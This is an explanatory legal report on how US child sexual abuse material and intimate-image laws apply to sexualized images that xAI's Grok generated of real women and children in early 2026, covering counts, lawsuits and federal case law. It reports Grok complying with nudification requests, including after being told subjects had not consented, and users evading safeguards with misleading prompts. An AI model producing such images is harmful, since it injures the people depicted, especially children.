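# US child sexual abuse material and intimate-image law applied to Grok-generated images

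## What Grok produced in January 2026 and how to sort the images

Grok is a generative AI system, developed by the company xAI, that answers questions and makes text, images and short videos on request. It is available inside the social network X and through a separate app and website. From late December 2025, X users in very large numbers asked Grok to edit photographs of real women and children to show them in little or no clothing, and Grok's own account posted the results publicly on X. Nudification is the use of software to give a real, clothed person a realistic naked or near-naked body. Tools for it already existed, but experts on online harassment told Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), for the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that the scale and the public setting were new.

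The questions for each picture are whether US law forbids it and, if so, whether the company that ran the model is liable or only the user who requested it. The answers depend on how much of the body the picture shows, whether the person in it exists, how old that person is, and who made the picture public. Much of the news coverage conflated these details.

"The company" refers to several companies. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023. Two years later xAI bought X Corp., which owns and operates the social network X, in an all-stock deal worth about $33 billion, according to the City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a consumer protection suit. So in January 2026 Grok's developer also owned the network where Grok's images appeared. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced its purchase of xAI on February 2, 2026, after the worst was over. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI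 chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports that the developer has since taken the name SpaceX Super Intelligence. Recent court filings use that name for the company then called xAI. Plaintiffs tend to sue these companies together, but which of them did what can still matter, because X Corp. runs a platform for other people's posts, while xAI runs a model that makes images.

### Two routes to a picture

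Users could publicly request an altered image by tagging @Grok, the chatbot's account on X, under somebody's photo. The account replied in the same thread with the altered picture. Anyone could read both the request and the reply, and Axios' *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* points out that this set Grok apart from its competitors. In late December, X added an "edit image" button for pictures on the platform, and DW dates the flood of complaints to that launch.

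Users could make images privately in Grok's standalone app and on its website. They could upload a photo, alter it and animate it into a clip of 6 to 15 seconds, and nobody else saw the result unless they shared it. Grok Imagine, the image tool that xAI launched on August 4, 2025, included a "Spicy" mode for sexually explicit images and video. The City of Baltimore, relying on an investigation by the magazine Wired, alleges that the app and website produced far more explicit material than the @Grok account did.

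The law may treat images that @Grok posted in public replies differently from images that users downloaded from the app, because some offenses cover publishing an image and others cover making or possessing one. When @Grok replied in a thread, software that xAI controlled posted the image publicly. When a user saved an image from the app and posted it elsewhere, the user published it, although xAI's model had generated it. A publication offense therefore fits the public reply much more easily than the private download, while a production or possession offense could fit either.

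### From the first reports to the restrictions

For months before January 2026, users had been using the public route to ask Grok to remove clothes from women's photos. Maiberg (2025) reported the practice for the technology site 404 Media on May 6, 2025, in *Grok AI allegedly misused to 'Remove Clothes' from women's photos on X*. Newcombe wrote in Gizmodo that Grok refused requests for full nudity at that time but answered others with a picture of the woman in lingerie or a bikini, occasionally through a link to a separate chat. Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* reported that the chatbot started refusing after the 404 Media report. By the end of May 2025, xAI had public notice of the problem and apparently some working way to refuse these requests.

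The refusals did not last. The City of Baltimore alleges that the output of nonconsensual images increased after the image tool became free to all users around August 7, 2025, then rose sharply after the release of Grok 4.1 around November 17. Virginia, which sued in November 2026, alleges that image generation and editing became available to all users in December 2025.

On December 28, the @Grok account posted an image of two young girls in sexualized attire. The same account later posted an "apology" that estimated the girls' ages at 12 to 16 and acknowledged that the image may have violated US law. *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the apology in full and notes that it was a response to a user's prompt. It is therefore poor evidence of what anyone at xAI believed, and the age estimate came from the model.

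Three days later Musk joined in by sharing a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger and colleagues counted 311,762 images from the account in the nine days before his posts and more than 4.4 million between December 31 and January 8, about fourteen times as many. On January 2, Reuters watched public requests for ten minutes and counted 102 attempts to put people in photographs into bikinis. Grok complied with roughly one in five, so counts of requests can't be used as counts of pictures. The same day, Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported that the account had published images of minors in minimal clothing, in apparent breach of an xAI policy against sexualizing children, and that some had since come down.

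X's first official response, on the first weekend of January, focused on users. Its safety team wrote that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content." The Ars Technica article *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* reproduces the statement. Authorities in Britain, India, the European Union and elsewhere opened inquiries, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

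X then limited Grok's image creation on the network to paying subscribers on January 8 or 9 (accounts differ), which sharply reduced the number of pictures. On January 14, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. X also said it would block all users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear through the Grok account and "Grok in X," but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). It did not specify the jurisdictions. Both promises concerned Grok on X, and X did not mention the separate app or website in either.

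AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit that tests AI systems and platforms, found people in minimal attire in about half of the images the account produced on the public route at the turn of the year. By January 13 and 14 the share had fallen below 10 percent, according to its report *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). X announced its measures only on the 14th, so they can hardly explain the whole drop, and xAI had probably begun tightening the filters earlier. Gaps remained even on this route, where Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still supplied leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

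Grok changed much less outside its public account. *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*, in The Independent, describes a test in which nine Reuters reporters submitted fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions. Between January 14 and 16, Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had told it that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 that the purpose was to degrade the person. A second round on January 27 and 28 produced 29 sexualized images in 43 attempts, but Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate was due to a change at xAI or to chance. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical or nearly identical requests. The test is evidence only about less explicit images, such as bikinis and poses, because the reporters did not ask for nudity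 or sex acts. AI Forensics found that Grok's app and website would produce full nudity and sexual acts, and on January 19 AI Forensics was still identifying Grok Imagine output that depicted suspected minors.

The company gives a different account of its conduct. It said in a statement that it acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that people who try to create such material should face prosecution (reported in Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*).

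### What the counts measured

The most commonly quoted figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies abuse on social networks. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted publicly on X in the 11 days from December 29 to January 8, and sorted them with the help of an AI tool. It counted 12,995 sexualized images (65 percent of the sample), including 101 that appeared to show children (0.5 percent). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reprints a table that scales these counts up to 3,002,712 sexualized images, including 23,338 of children. These estimates are less precise than they look. Because the sample included only 101 images of children, sampling error alone puts the estimate for children anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for any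 sorting mistakes. On January 15, 29 percent of the 101 were still accessible on X.

Conger and colleagues made a separate, more conservative estimate. They ran 525,000 images from January 1 to 7 through two AI models, one to detect women and one to classify images as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 percent of the 4.4 million images posted in nine days, or 1.8 million, most likely showed sexualized women. The estimate excludes men and children, which partly explains why it is lower than CCDH's 3 million.

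AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analyzed a different sample, which is easy to confuse with CCDH's because both contain about 20,000 images and their dates overlap. The AI Forensics sample covers December 25 to January 1, mostly before the surge. In it, 53 percent of images contained people in minimal attire, and 2 percent showed someone whom Google's Gemini model classified as looking 18 or younger. The 2 percent does not measure the same thing as CCDH's 0.5 percent, because it is a share of all the images, however the person was dressed, and it includes 18-year-olds, who are adults under federal law.

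Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh followed the @Grok account for 24 hours in the first full week of January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour.

None of these figures is a count of illegal images. CCDH's definition of "sexualized" covers sexual positions and sexual fluids, but also any photorealistic person in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing," according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. No statute in this field makes an image illegal just because it shows someone in an ordinary swimsuit. CCDH also did not consider users' prompts, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and images of people the model invented, which the law often treats differently. The 23,000 figure is likewise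 an estimate of images that appear to show children in a sexualized way. Nobody has published how many of those would meet the federal definition of child sexual abuse material, and it could be a small fraction.

These counts may understate the most serious material, because they all cover only what @Grok posted in public. Nobody outside the company has a comparable figure for the app and website, and the most serious reports come from there or from places that researchers cannot sample. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) reports that the foundation, a British organization that works against child sexual abuse online, found "criminal imagery" on a dark web forum in early January, including topless pictures of girls. The link to Grok depends on the forum users' own claims.

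### Five types of image

For legal purposes, it helps to sort the images by whether the person is real, whether the person is a child, and what the picture exposes, rather than by whether they are "sexualized." This gives five types.

| Type | What the picture shows |
|---|---|
| Explicit image of a real child | A real, recognizable child, wholly or partly naked or in a sexual act |
| Real child in minimal clothing | A real, recognizable child in swimwear, underwear or the like, with the intimate parts of the body covered |
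| Nude or explicit image of a real adult | A real, recognizable adult, with intimate parts uncovered or in a sexual act |
| Real adult in minimal clothing | A real, recognizable adult in swimwear, underwear or the like, with the intimate parts covered |
| Realistic child who does not exist | A lifelike child whom the model invented, matching no actual person |

A "real child" here means what federal law calls an identifiable minor, an actual person who is recognizable by face or other features and who was under 18 when the image was made or when the photo it is based on was taken. If someone feeds Grok a school photo of a woman who is now 30, the resulting image belongs in the rows for children. There is no row for images of adults who do not exist, because they involve no child and no one whose consent could be missing.

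Some images do not fit neatly into the table's categories. Transparent fabric, which appeared often in January, falls between covered and uncovered, and a court would have to decide what the picture actually displays. For images of children, the federal child sexual abuse statutes require "sexually explicit conduct," a list of acts and displays that includes the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, anus or pubic area. A nude picture of a child may or may not meet that requirement, and some pictures of a clothed child might.

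Judging by the researchers' descriptions, images of adults in minimal clothing seem to have been by far the most common type on the public route, although no one has sorted the images this way. The December 28 image shows two children in minimal clothing, and it is not known whether the girls are real.

### The law in outline

In a criminal case, a government prosecutor must prove the offense beyond a reasonable doubt, and a conviction can mean prison. In a civil case, the person harmed or a public body, such as a state attorney general, sues for money or a court order and only has to show that its claims are more likely true than not. The same image can lead to both kinds of case. Federal law applies nationwide, but each state adds its own crimes and grounds for suing, so the same act may have different consequences in Virginia and Texas.

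The federal statutes on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which still use the older term "child pornography," make it a crime to produce, distribute, receive or possess images of minors in sexually explicit conduct. This includes morphed images, which are altered so that a real child appears to take part in such conduct. Masha's Law lets victims of listed federal child exploitation crimes sue for damages. Prosecutors use a federal obscenity law for images of invented children. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Hendrix she had seen the Justice Department use that law in at least half a dozen cases over AI images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid report. State deepfake laws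 prohibit some of the same conduct, mostly by targeting the person who publishes the images, and attorneys general now use state consumer protection laws to sue the company itself.

Two other bodies of law can protect against liability. Section 230, a federal law of 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, but it does not protect against federal criminal charges. The First Amendment limits what any of these laws may punish. The Supreme Court has held that it protects wholly invented images of children unless they are obscene, but the federal appeals courts that have considered morphed images of real children have mostly refused them that protection, as Pfefferkorn explains.

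Most of the criminal provisions also require the prosecutor to show what the defendant knew or intended. This may be easy to show for the users, since many typed their requests in public under their own account names, which surprised Pfefferkorn. It is harder to show for a company. In early January the @Grok account was posting close to half a million images a day, and it is unlikely that any employee looked at more than a small fraction of them beforehand. By then, however, people at xAI could read in the newspapers what kind of images the model was making. Congress did not explicitly address whether that general awareness counts as knowledge of a particular illegal image, since it wrote most of the statutes with a human photographer, dealer or collector in mind.

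## Three views of who answers for the images

Either the user who requested a Grok image or xAI, whose model generated it, could be considered its maker. Senator Ron Wyden, many state attorneys general and the lawyers for people in the pictures blame xAI, which blames users. A third, less settled view is that current statutes don't fit either of them well, so legislatures have to write new ones. Nobody in the dispute defends the users, and xAI condemns explicit images of children as strongly as its opponents do.

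### The company made the images

Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who helped write Section 230, told Gizmodo by email in early January 2026 that chatbots have no protection under that law "for content they generate," and that companies should be "held fully responsible for the criminal and harmful results." He wanted the states to act if the federal Justice Department would not. Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn’t Cover Elon Musk’s Ass* explains the law's purpose with the example of a telephone company, which is not responsible when callers plan a crime on its lines. If Wyden is right, the comparison fails for Grok, because it generated the images rather than only carrying them between users.

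The argument starts from how the images were made. A user on X supplied a line of text and a photograph, often one posted by someone else, and the model generated a body and fitted it to the person's face and pose. xAI trained the model and decided what it would refuse, and xAI's own account posted the results in the public threads. In a letter to xAI, 35 state attorneys general conceded that "bad actors" played a part and that other AI products had similar problems. They still thought Grok deserved special attention because it let people produce such images with "the click of a button." The law firm Kelley Drye summarizes the letter in *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*.

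Much of the case against the company concerns its safeguards, since blocking some requests and allowing others is a choice. Gizmodo's reporters found that Grok would not give usable instructions for an atomic bomb. In their tests in August 2025, the "Spicy" video mode sometimes showed women fully naked but men only shirtless. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argues that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature." Rankin reports that his lawsuit quotes Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions that steer the model, which xAI had published. They included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply a minor.

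Oregon sued on November 23, 2026, the same day as Virginia. It alleges that Grok lacked standard industry protections. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) lists these as adequate adversarial testing before release, filters on both prompts and outputs, outside evaluations, and effective monitoring of how users got past restrictions.

The company's opponents also argue that it gained from the images. In *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, from the D.C. Attorney General's office, Washington's attorney general says X "encouraged and profited from" the mass production of deepfake pornography. Virginia alleges that limiting image generation to paying subscribers "simply made that generation profitable." The plaintiffs in a class action of January 23 allege that xAI knew the danger to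 women and girls and chose to "capitalize on" the demand for humiliating images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). In a later class action, the plaintiff alleges that xAI feeds Grok's abusive outputs back into its training, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

One plaintiff, known as Jane Doe 4, alleges that her stepfather made more than 7,000 images from a photo of her at age 11, and that he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. Mike Masnick, who writes about technology law, quotes this account in the July 2026 Techdirt article *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*. If a court accepted the allegation, it would mean that Grok's weak safeguards led the stepfather to choose it and also helped him make the images.

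This view can succeed even if the company is not the only maker. In a January 2026 letter, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused xAI of "creating, facilitating, or aiding and abetting" the creation and publication of sexual images of minors. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* cites both criminal and civil statutes. Under the aiding and abetting theory, xAI and the user could both be liable for the same image. But aiding and abetting normally requires an intent to help with the wrong, and Bonta would have to show that intent through the company's decisions about its product.

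### The user made them

On January 3, 2026, Musk warned in a post that people who made illegal content with Grok would face "the same consequences" as people who uploaded it. Someone who uploads an illegal picture to X is its source, and X only hosts it. Musk likewise treats the person who prompts Grok as the source of the image, and the model as a tool.

xAI set out the position more fully in its reply to the Virginia and Oregon lawsuits. It blamed users who had broken its terms of service on purpose and had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards." Silverman quotes the statement at length. According to xAI, automated classifiers screen every prompt before Grok makes an image and check every output afterwards. The company says it keeps adjusting these protections as abusers change tactics, and that it acts against their accounts and notifies law enforcement.

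xAI's rules forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons" and "sexualizing or exploiting children," among other things. In court, xAI has called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control," a phrase that Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) quotes.

This phrase has a good argument behind it. Some of the facts that make an image illegal may be known only to the user, such as who is in the photo, how old they are and whether they agreed. Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and he evidently had no objection to it. The same edit of a stranger's photo could be a serious wrong, though the model would do the same thing in both cases. The user also sets out to produce a particular picture of a particular person, and criminal law mostly punishes people for what they intend.

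The argument is weaker where the user hid nothing. In the Reuters test of January 2026, reporters told Grok that the people in the photos had not consented, and it usually complied anyway. Many people who tagged @Grok in public threads asked directly for what they wanted, so it is hard to see which safeguard they circumvented.

The position also has support outside xAI. Masnick, a sharp critic of Musk, writes that he has long argued for holding users, rather than the platform, liable for their violations.

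### xAI's suit against a user

On July 14, 2026, xAI took this argument to federal court in Texas, filing *X.AI LLC v. Harwood* in the Northern District's Wichita Falls division. The case went to Judge Reed O'Connor. The 12-page complaint opens with a screenshot of Musk's January post. The defendant, Terry Wayne Harwood, is a 67-year-old man from South Carolina, where authorities arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors.

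xAI alleges that Harwood uploaded non-sexual photographs of adults and minors and used Grok to turn them into explicit images without the subjects' knowledge or consent. Maruf (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, adds two details from the complaint: Harwood allegedly opened several accounts, and he wrote "misleading prompts" to get around built-in safeguards. xAI calls this a "calculated scheme to weaponize Plaintiff's tool for criminal ends" that exposed the company to legal risk and damaged its reputation. Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*, reports xAI's figures on its wider enforcement: 52,222 suspended accounts and 73,604 reports in 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports. xAI credits these measures with at least 244 arrests.

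xAI bases its claims on contract law. It argues that Harwood accepted its terms of service and acceptable use policy by using Grok, and that he broke them by making CSAM and nonconsensual explicit images. It asks the court to declare that he breached the terms, award unspecified damages and bar him from Grok permanently.

xAI also invokes an indemnification clause, which is a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. Under this clause, users agree to pay any claims and legal costs that arise from their use of the service, including from their "User Content or Outputs." If one of the people in Harwood's images sued xAI and won, xAI could pass the bill to him. The clause would not stop that person from suing xAI, because she never agreed to it. Nor would it be worth much if Harwood could not pay. Masnick found no sign in July that any of the alleged victims had sued xAI, and he wondered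 what the company hoped to gain from the clause at that point.

Masnick mainly objects that xAI is shifting blame. He writes that Musk had publicly joked about this kind of use and that the company "built and promoted the machine," but its complaint leaves that out. He also notes that the contract argument has no obvious limit, since xAI could use it against someone who had broken its terms of service but no law. Tech Brew compares the case with Microsoft's 2024 suit against a group that had allegedly stolen access keys and hacked an image generator to make harmful pictures. There is no evidence that Harwood hacked anything. He seems to have used features that xAI offered to its customers, which makes the "neutral tool" description harder for the company to defend.

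Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes the case as apparently the first that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. xAI had already used its terms against another user, Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children. She sued xAI in January over images that she says Grok made of her, and xAI sued her in Texas, alleging that she had breached its terms by going to court in New York. The Texas case is also before O'Connor, and St. Clair calls it "jurisdictional bullying," according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v St Clair* (2026).

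Harwood may be able to dispute that he agreed to the terms. In August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled in an unrelated privacy case that Grok's sign-up and chat screens do not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports the ruling, which concerned a clause about where users may sue. The ruling does not bind the Texas court, but a judge who followed its reasoning could also reject xAI's other contract claims. The press does not seem to have reported any ruling in *Harwood* as of December 6, 2026.

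### Existing law fits badly

Both positions above assume that the law will apply to the responsible party once a court has identified it. One reason to doubt this is that most of the images Grok posted publicly seem not to have been explicit enough for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers pictures that show uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipples, or sexual conduct.

Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford policy fellow, thinks many of the skimpiest bikini pictures could still be illegal. Padilla (2026) reports in *Will Musk's Grok Be Held Accountable for Flood of Sexualized, Fake Images* that she urged people to request their removal, because the law gives companies a reason to take down doubtful pictures rather than risk Federal Trade Commission penalties. Her advice was of limited use that month because the removal duty did not begin until May.

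In the two November lawsuits, Virginia and Oregon sued under consumer protection statutes, mainly for misrepresenting how safe the products were, rather than accusing the companies of the crime of making CSAM. Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation. This may be good tactics, because a misleading promise is easier to prove than knowledge of a particular picture. But it leaves another gap, because it treats the wrong as one against consumers, and a woman whose photo a stranger altered may never have used Grok or read about its safeguards. Silverman notes that Oregon itself cites a policy brief that raises questions about how to hold AI developers accountable when people use their tools for such images.

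Minnesota's legislature went furthest in filling the gap. In 2026 it passed, almost unanimously, a civil law against providing nudification tools, so that the state can act before users do harm rather than pursue them one by one afterward. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law in September, calling this choice "a direct response to the unique harms stemming from the new technology" (quoted in Klasfeld 2026, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*).

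Pfefferkorn's comments to Padilla support the diagnosis more than the remedy. She said that "there was no reason why they couldn't just disable that feature," which attributes the episode's length to X's decision, and she did not call for a new statute. New criminal laws could not apply to the January 2026 images in any case, because the Constitution forbids retroactive punishment.

### Where the views part

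**Is the image illegal?** The two sides are often talking about different images. Musk's warning covers "illegal content," and xAI's November statement covers "explicit" images of minors and real people. The attorneys general complain about "sexualized" images, a much larger group that includes adults in swimwear. Even if xAI is right that it prohibits explicit images, that may not answer the complaint about the others.

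Whether an image is the user's act alone or also xAI's depends partly on how the user requested it. Harwood allegedly made deceptive requests in private, while other users made plain requests in public and got a public reply from xAI's account. A court could reasonably blame only the user in Harwood's case, but both the user and xAI in the public ones.

On January 14, Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, as Sherwood News reported. Six months later, his company alleged in *Harwood* that a user had made CSAM with Grok. The two statements are compatible because Musk spoke only about what he himself knew that day.

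Oregon tries to show earlier knowledge through the companies' reports to NCMEC. It alleges that xAI and X Corp. together filed 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026. These totals do not measure Grok's output. xAI counted only 73,604 reports of its own between January and mid-July. If that figure is complete, X Corp. filed at least 66% of the January reports, and its users also upload illegal material made without AI.

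Wyden's answer on whether Section 230 applies carries political weight, but courts interpret the text that Congress passed and owe little deference to what one of its drafters says thirty years later. xAI's description of Grok as a "neutral tool" also matters, because judges have used similar words for services that Section 230 protects.

**How far may new laws go?** xAI sued to block Minnesota's law on free-speech grounds, with the Justice Department's support, though the company does not dispute that the state has an interest in curbing these images. Masnick, a critic of the company, also objects to the law. In Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), he grants that people have good reason to dislike nudification apps but argues that Minnesota's ban is not narrowly tailored enough. Frank's September order decided only that the state may enforce the law while the case continues.

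## When a generated image of a real child is illegal under federal law

The federal crimes of producing, distributing, receiving and possessing CSAM all depend on definitions in section 2256 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Even a degrading picture of a child is not CSAM unless it meets those definitions, and federal law has no offense of sexualizing a child in a picture. Who counts as the producer or distributor of a Grok image is a separate question. To be CSAM, a picture must show "sexually explicit conduct" and be connected to a child in one of three ways.

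### Three connections to a child

Section 2256(8), in the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, sets out the connections in clauses (A), (B) and (C). Clause (A) covers a picture whose production involved a real minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, such as a photograph or film of abuse. Grok doesn't photograph anyone, so clause (A) matters mainly when a user uploads a picture that is already CSAM.

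Clause (B) covers a digital or computer-generated image that shows a minor in such conduct or is "indistinguishable" from one that does. An image is indistinguishable if an ordinary viewer would conclude that the child in it is real. Drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings are exempt. The clause does not require the child to exist, which makes it constitutionally vulnerable.

Clause (C) covers morphed images, which are created or altered so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. It fits nudification best because the child doesn't have to have done what the picture shows. The child must be recognizable as an actual person, by face or another feature such as a birthmark, but prosecutors don't have to prove the child's name. A childhood photo is enough even if the person is now an adult, so Jane Doe 4 would qualify whatever her age when her stepfather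 allegedly made the images. An adult would not qualify if the altered photo was taken when she was already an adult, even if the alteration makes her look like a child.

A realistic explicit fake of a real child meets both (B) and (C), but clause (B) uses a narrower definition of sexually explicit conduct. Under (B), the conduct must be either "graphic," meaning that a viewer can see some part of the genitals or pubic area, or one of certain kinds of simulated conduct. Clause (C) does not require this visibility. A prosecutor with a picture of a real child in a swimsuit would therefore rely on (C), although the word "simulated" might also allow an argument under (B).

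### What counts as sexually explicit conduct

The definition that applies to clause (C) lists sexual intercourse, bestiality, masturbation, sadistic or masochistic abuse, and the "lascivious exhibition of the anus, genitals, or pubic area." The conduct may be actual or simulated. Courts can usually recognize a sexual act in a picture easily, so most of the difficult cases are about lascivious exhibition.

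That list does not include breasts, so a picture that exposes only a girl's chest is not a lascivious exhibition under federal law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, however, uses a different definition of nudity that includes female nipples. The topless pictures of girls that the Internet Watch Foundation found on a dark web forum were "criminal imagery" under British law but might not be CSAM under US federal law.

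Nudity alone is not enough either. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court said that someone who wrongly believes a harmless picture of a child in a bathtub is lascivious has not committed the offense, because the material must actually meet the definition.

Congress did not define "lascivious." Most courts look for guidance to *United States v. Dost*, a 1986 decision of a federal trial court in California, which suggested six factors:

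1. whether the picture focuses on the child's genitals or pubic area;
2. whether the setting is sexually suggestive;
3. whether the child's pose is unnatural, or the clothing inappropriate for the child's age;
4. whether the child is naked, partly clothed or fully clothed;
5. whether the picture suggests coyness or willingness to engage in sexual activity;
6. whether somebody designed the picture to arouse the viewer.

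A picture does not have to meet all six factors, and jurors decide how much weight each one deserves. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026), filed in the Supreme Court in April against Daniel Kroeker, seven federal appeals courts endorse the factors as an aid, four have not taken a firm position, and only the D.C. Circuit has declined to adopt them. Some courts have added factors. A jury instruction that the Eighth Circuit approved also included whether the picture portrays the child as a sexual object and whether it has a caption.

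Whether a picture of a child in the bath is illegal can depend heavily on its framing. The Supreme Court's harmless example had the same setting as the picture in Kroeker's case, but Kroeker's picture focused on the child's genitals. He had asked another man online for an intimate picture of the man's six-year-old son and received this one. A jury convicted Kroeker of receiving child pornography, and the Tenth Circuit upheld the conviction in 2025.

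### Clothed children and *United States v. Knox*

The leading decision on clothed children is the Third Circuit's *United States of America v. Stephen A. Knox* (1994). Knox had bought videotapes of girls between 10 and 17 in bikinis, leotards and underwear. The government conceded that none of the girls was nude and that clothing always covered the genitals and pubic area. But the camera zoomed in on that area for long stretches, and the seller's catalog made the tapes' purpose clear. The court held that the statute contains "no nudity or discernibility requirement" and upheld the conviction.

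After the Supreme Court agreed to hear Knox's appeal in 1993, the Justice Department, by then under President Clinton, briefly switched to a narrower reading of the statute. It argued that the child's genitals or pubic area had to be at least somewhat visible, though transparent clothing or clothing tight enough to reveal the contours would meet this requirement. It also argued that the child herself had to be acting or posing lasciviously. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Third Circuit to reconsider in light of this position, and the Third Circuit rejected the narrower reading.

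Congress agreed that September. It passed a declaration, printed in the notes to the U.S. Code, that "exhibition" had never been limited to nudity or to outlines visible through clothing, and that photographing a minor "in such a way as to exhibit the child in a lascivious manner" is enough. Clause (C) was added only in 1996, but it relies on the same phrase Congress was explaining.

The Justice Department no longer defends its 1993 position. In a second brief, filed in May 2026 in a case against Robert Hutton, it described those arguments as "quickly repudiated." Trial judges still tell juries that an exhibition can include areas covered by clothing, as they did in Kroeker's case and in *United States v. Shannon Donoho*, a Seventh Circuit case.

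The Third Circuit read *Knox* narrowly in a later civil case. It said that every part of the body can send erotic signals, but that Congress had criminalized only pictures of the genitals or pubic area, and only when these are the subject of a lascivious exhibition. It read *Knox* as extending "exhibition" to pictures that make those areas "focal." A suggestive picture of a clothed child that does not focus on those areas would fall outside this reading.

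Recent convictions for images of covered children are hard to interpret because the cases tend to involve more explicit material as well. In *United States of America v. Brett Morgan* (2026), decided on November 5, the Tenth Circuit upheld all the convictions of a man who secretly filmed five girls. One video and photo behind the charges showed a girl's covered genitals. But most of the recordings showed naked children, and six of the ten counts were for attempted production, which depends on what the defendant was trying to make and does not require the finished picture to qualify.

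### The narrower reading in *United States v. Hillie*

The main challenge to the majority approach is the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Charles Hillie* (2022). Hillie hid cameras in a bedroom and a bathroom and filmed his girlfriend's daughter undressing and washing. A jury convicted him of producing and possessing child pornography. The appeals court threw out those convictions because the girl was doing nothing sexual in the videos. It left his separate convictions for sexual abuse in place.

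The court gave three main reasons for rejecting the *Dost* factors. *Dost* assumed that Congress had broadened the law in 1984 by replacing "lewd" with "lascivious," but the Supreme Court treats the two words as synonyms. *Dost* also overlooked Supreme Court decisions that tie the phrase to "hard core" sexual conduct. Finally, its sixth factor concerns the effect on the viewer, but the statute defines conduct, so the exhibition must be in what the picture shows the child doing.

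The opinion first published in 2021 set a stricter test. It required the display to suggest one of the other sexual acts on the statutory list, which would have made "lascivious exhibition" almost redundant. Judge Gregory Katsas made this objection when the full D.C. Circuit considered rehearing the case, and the panel revised its test. The child must now display the listed areas in a way that connotes that she, or someone or something else in the picture, "exhibits sexual desire or an inclination to engage in any type of sexual activity." Katsas understood this to mean revealing private parts in a sexually suggestive way, whatever the child herself intends. Three judges still wanted the full court to rehear the case, and Judge Neomi Rao wrote for them that no other circuit read the statute so narrowly.

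*Hillie* helps a defendant less when the image is artificial. The girl in Hillie's videos was real, so he could record only what she actually did, whereas an image model can generate a new pose, expression or second person. If Grok turned a school photo into a picture of the same child naked in a seductive pose, the picture could meet even the *Hillie* test, because clause (C) depends only on what the child *appears* to be doing. If Grok merely replaced her clothes with a swimsuit and kept her pose, the picture would probably not meet the test.

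### *Free Speech Coalition* and the child who does not exist

The First Amendment also limits the definition. The Supreme Court held in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that states may ban sexual images of children even if the images are not obscene, mainly because of the harm to the children used to make them, which continues as the images circulate. The Court held in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) that a state may also punish people for possessing such material at home.

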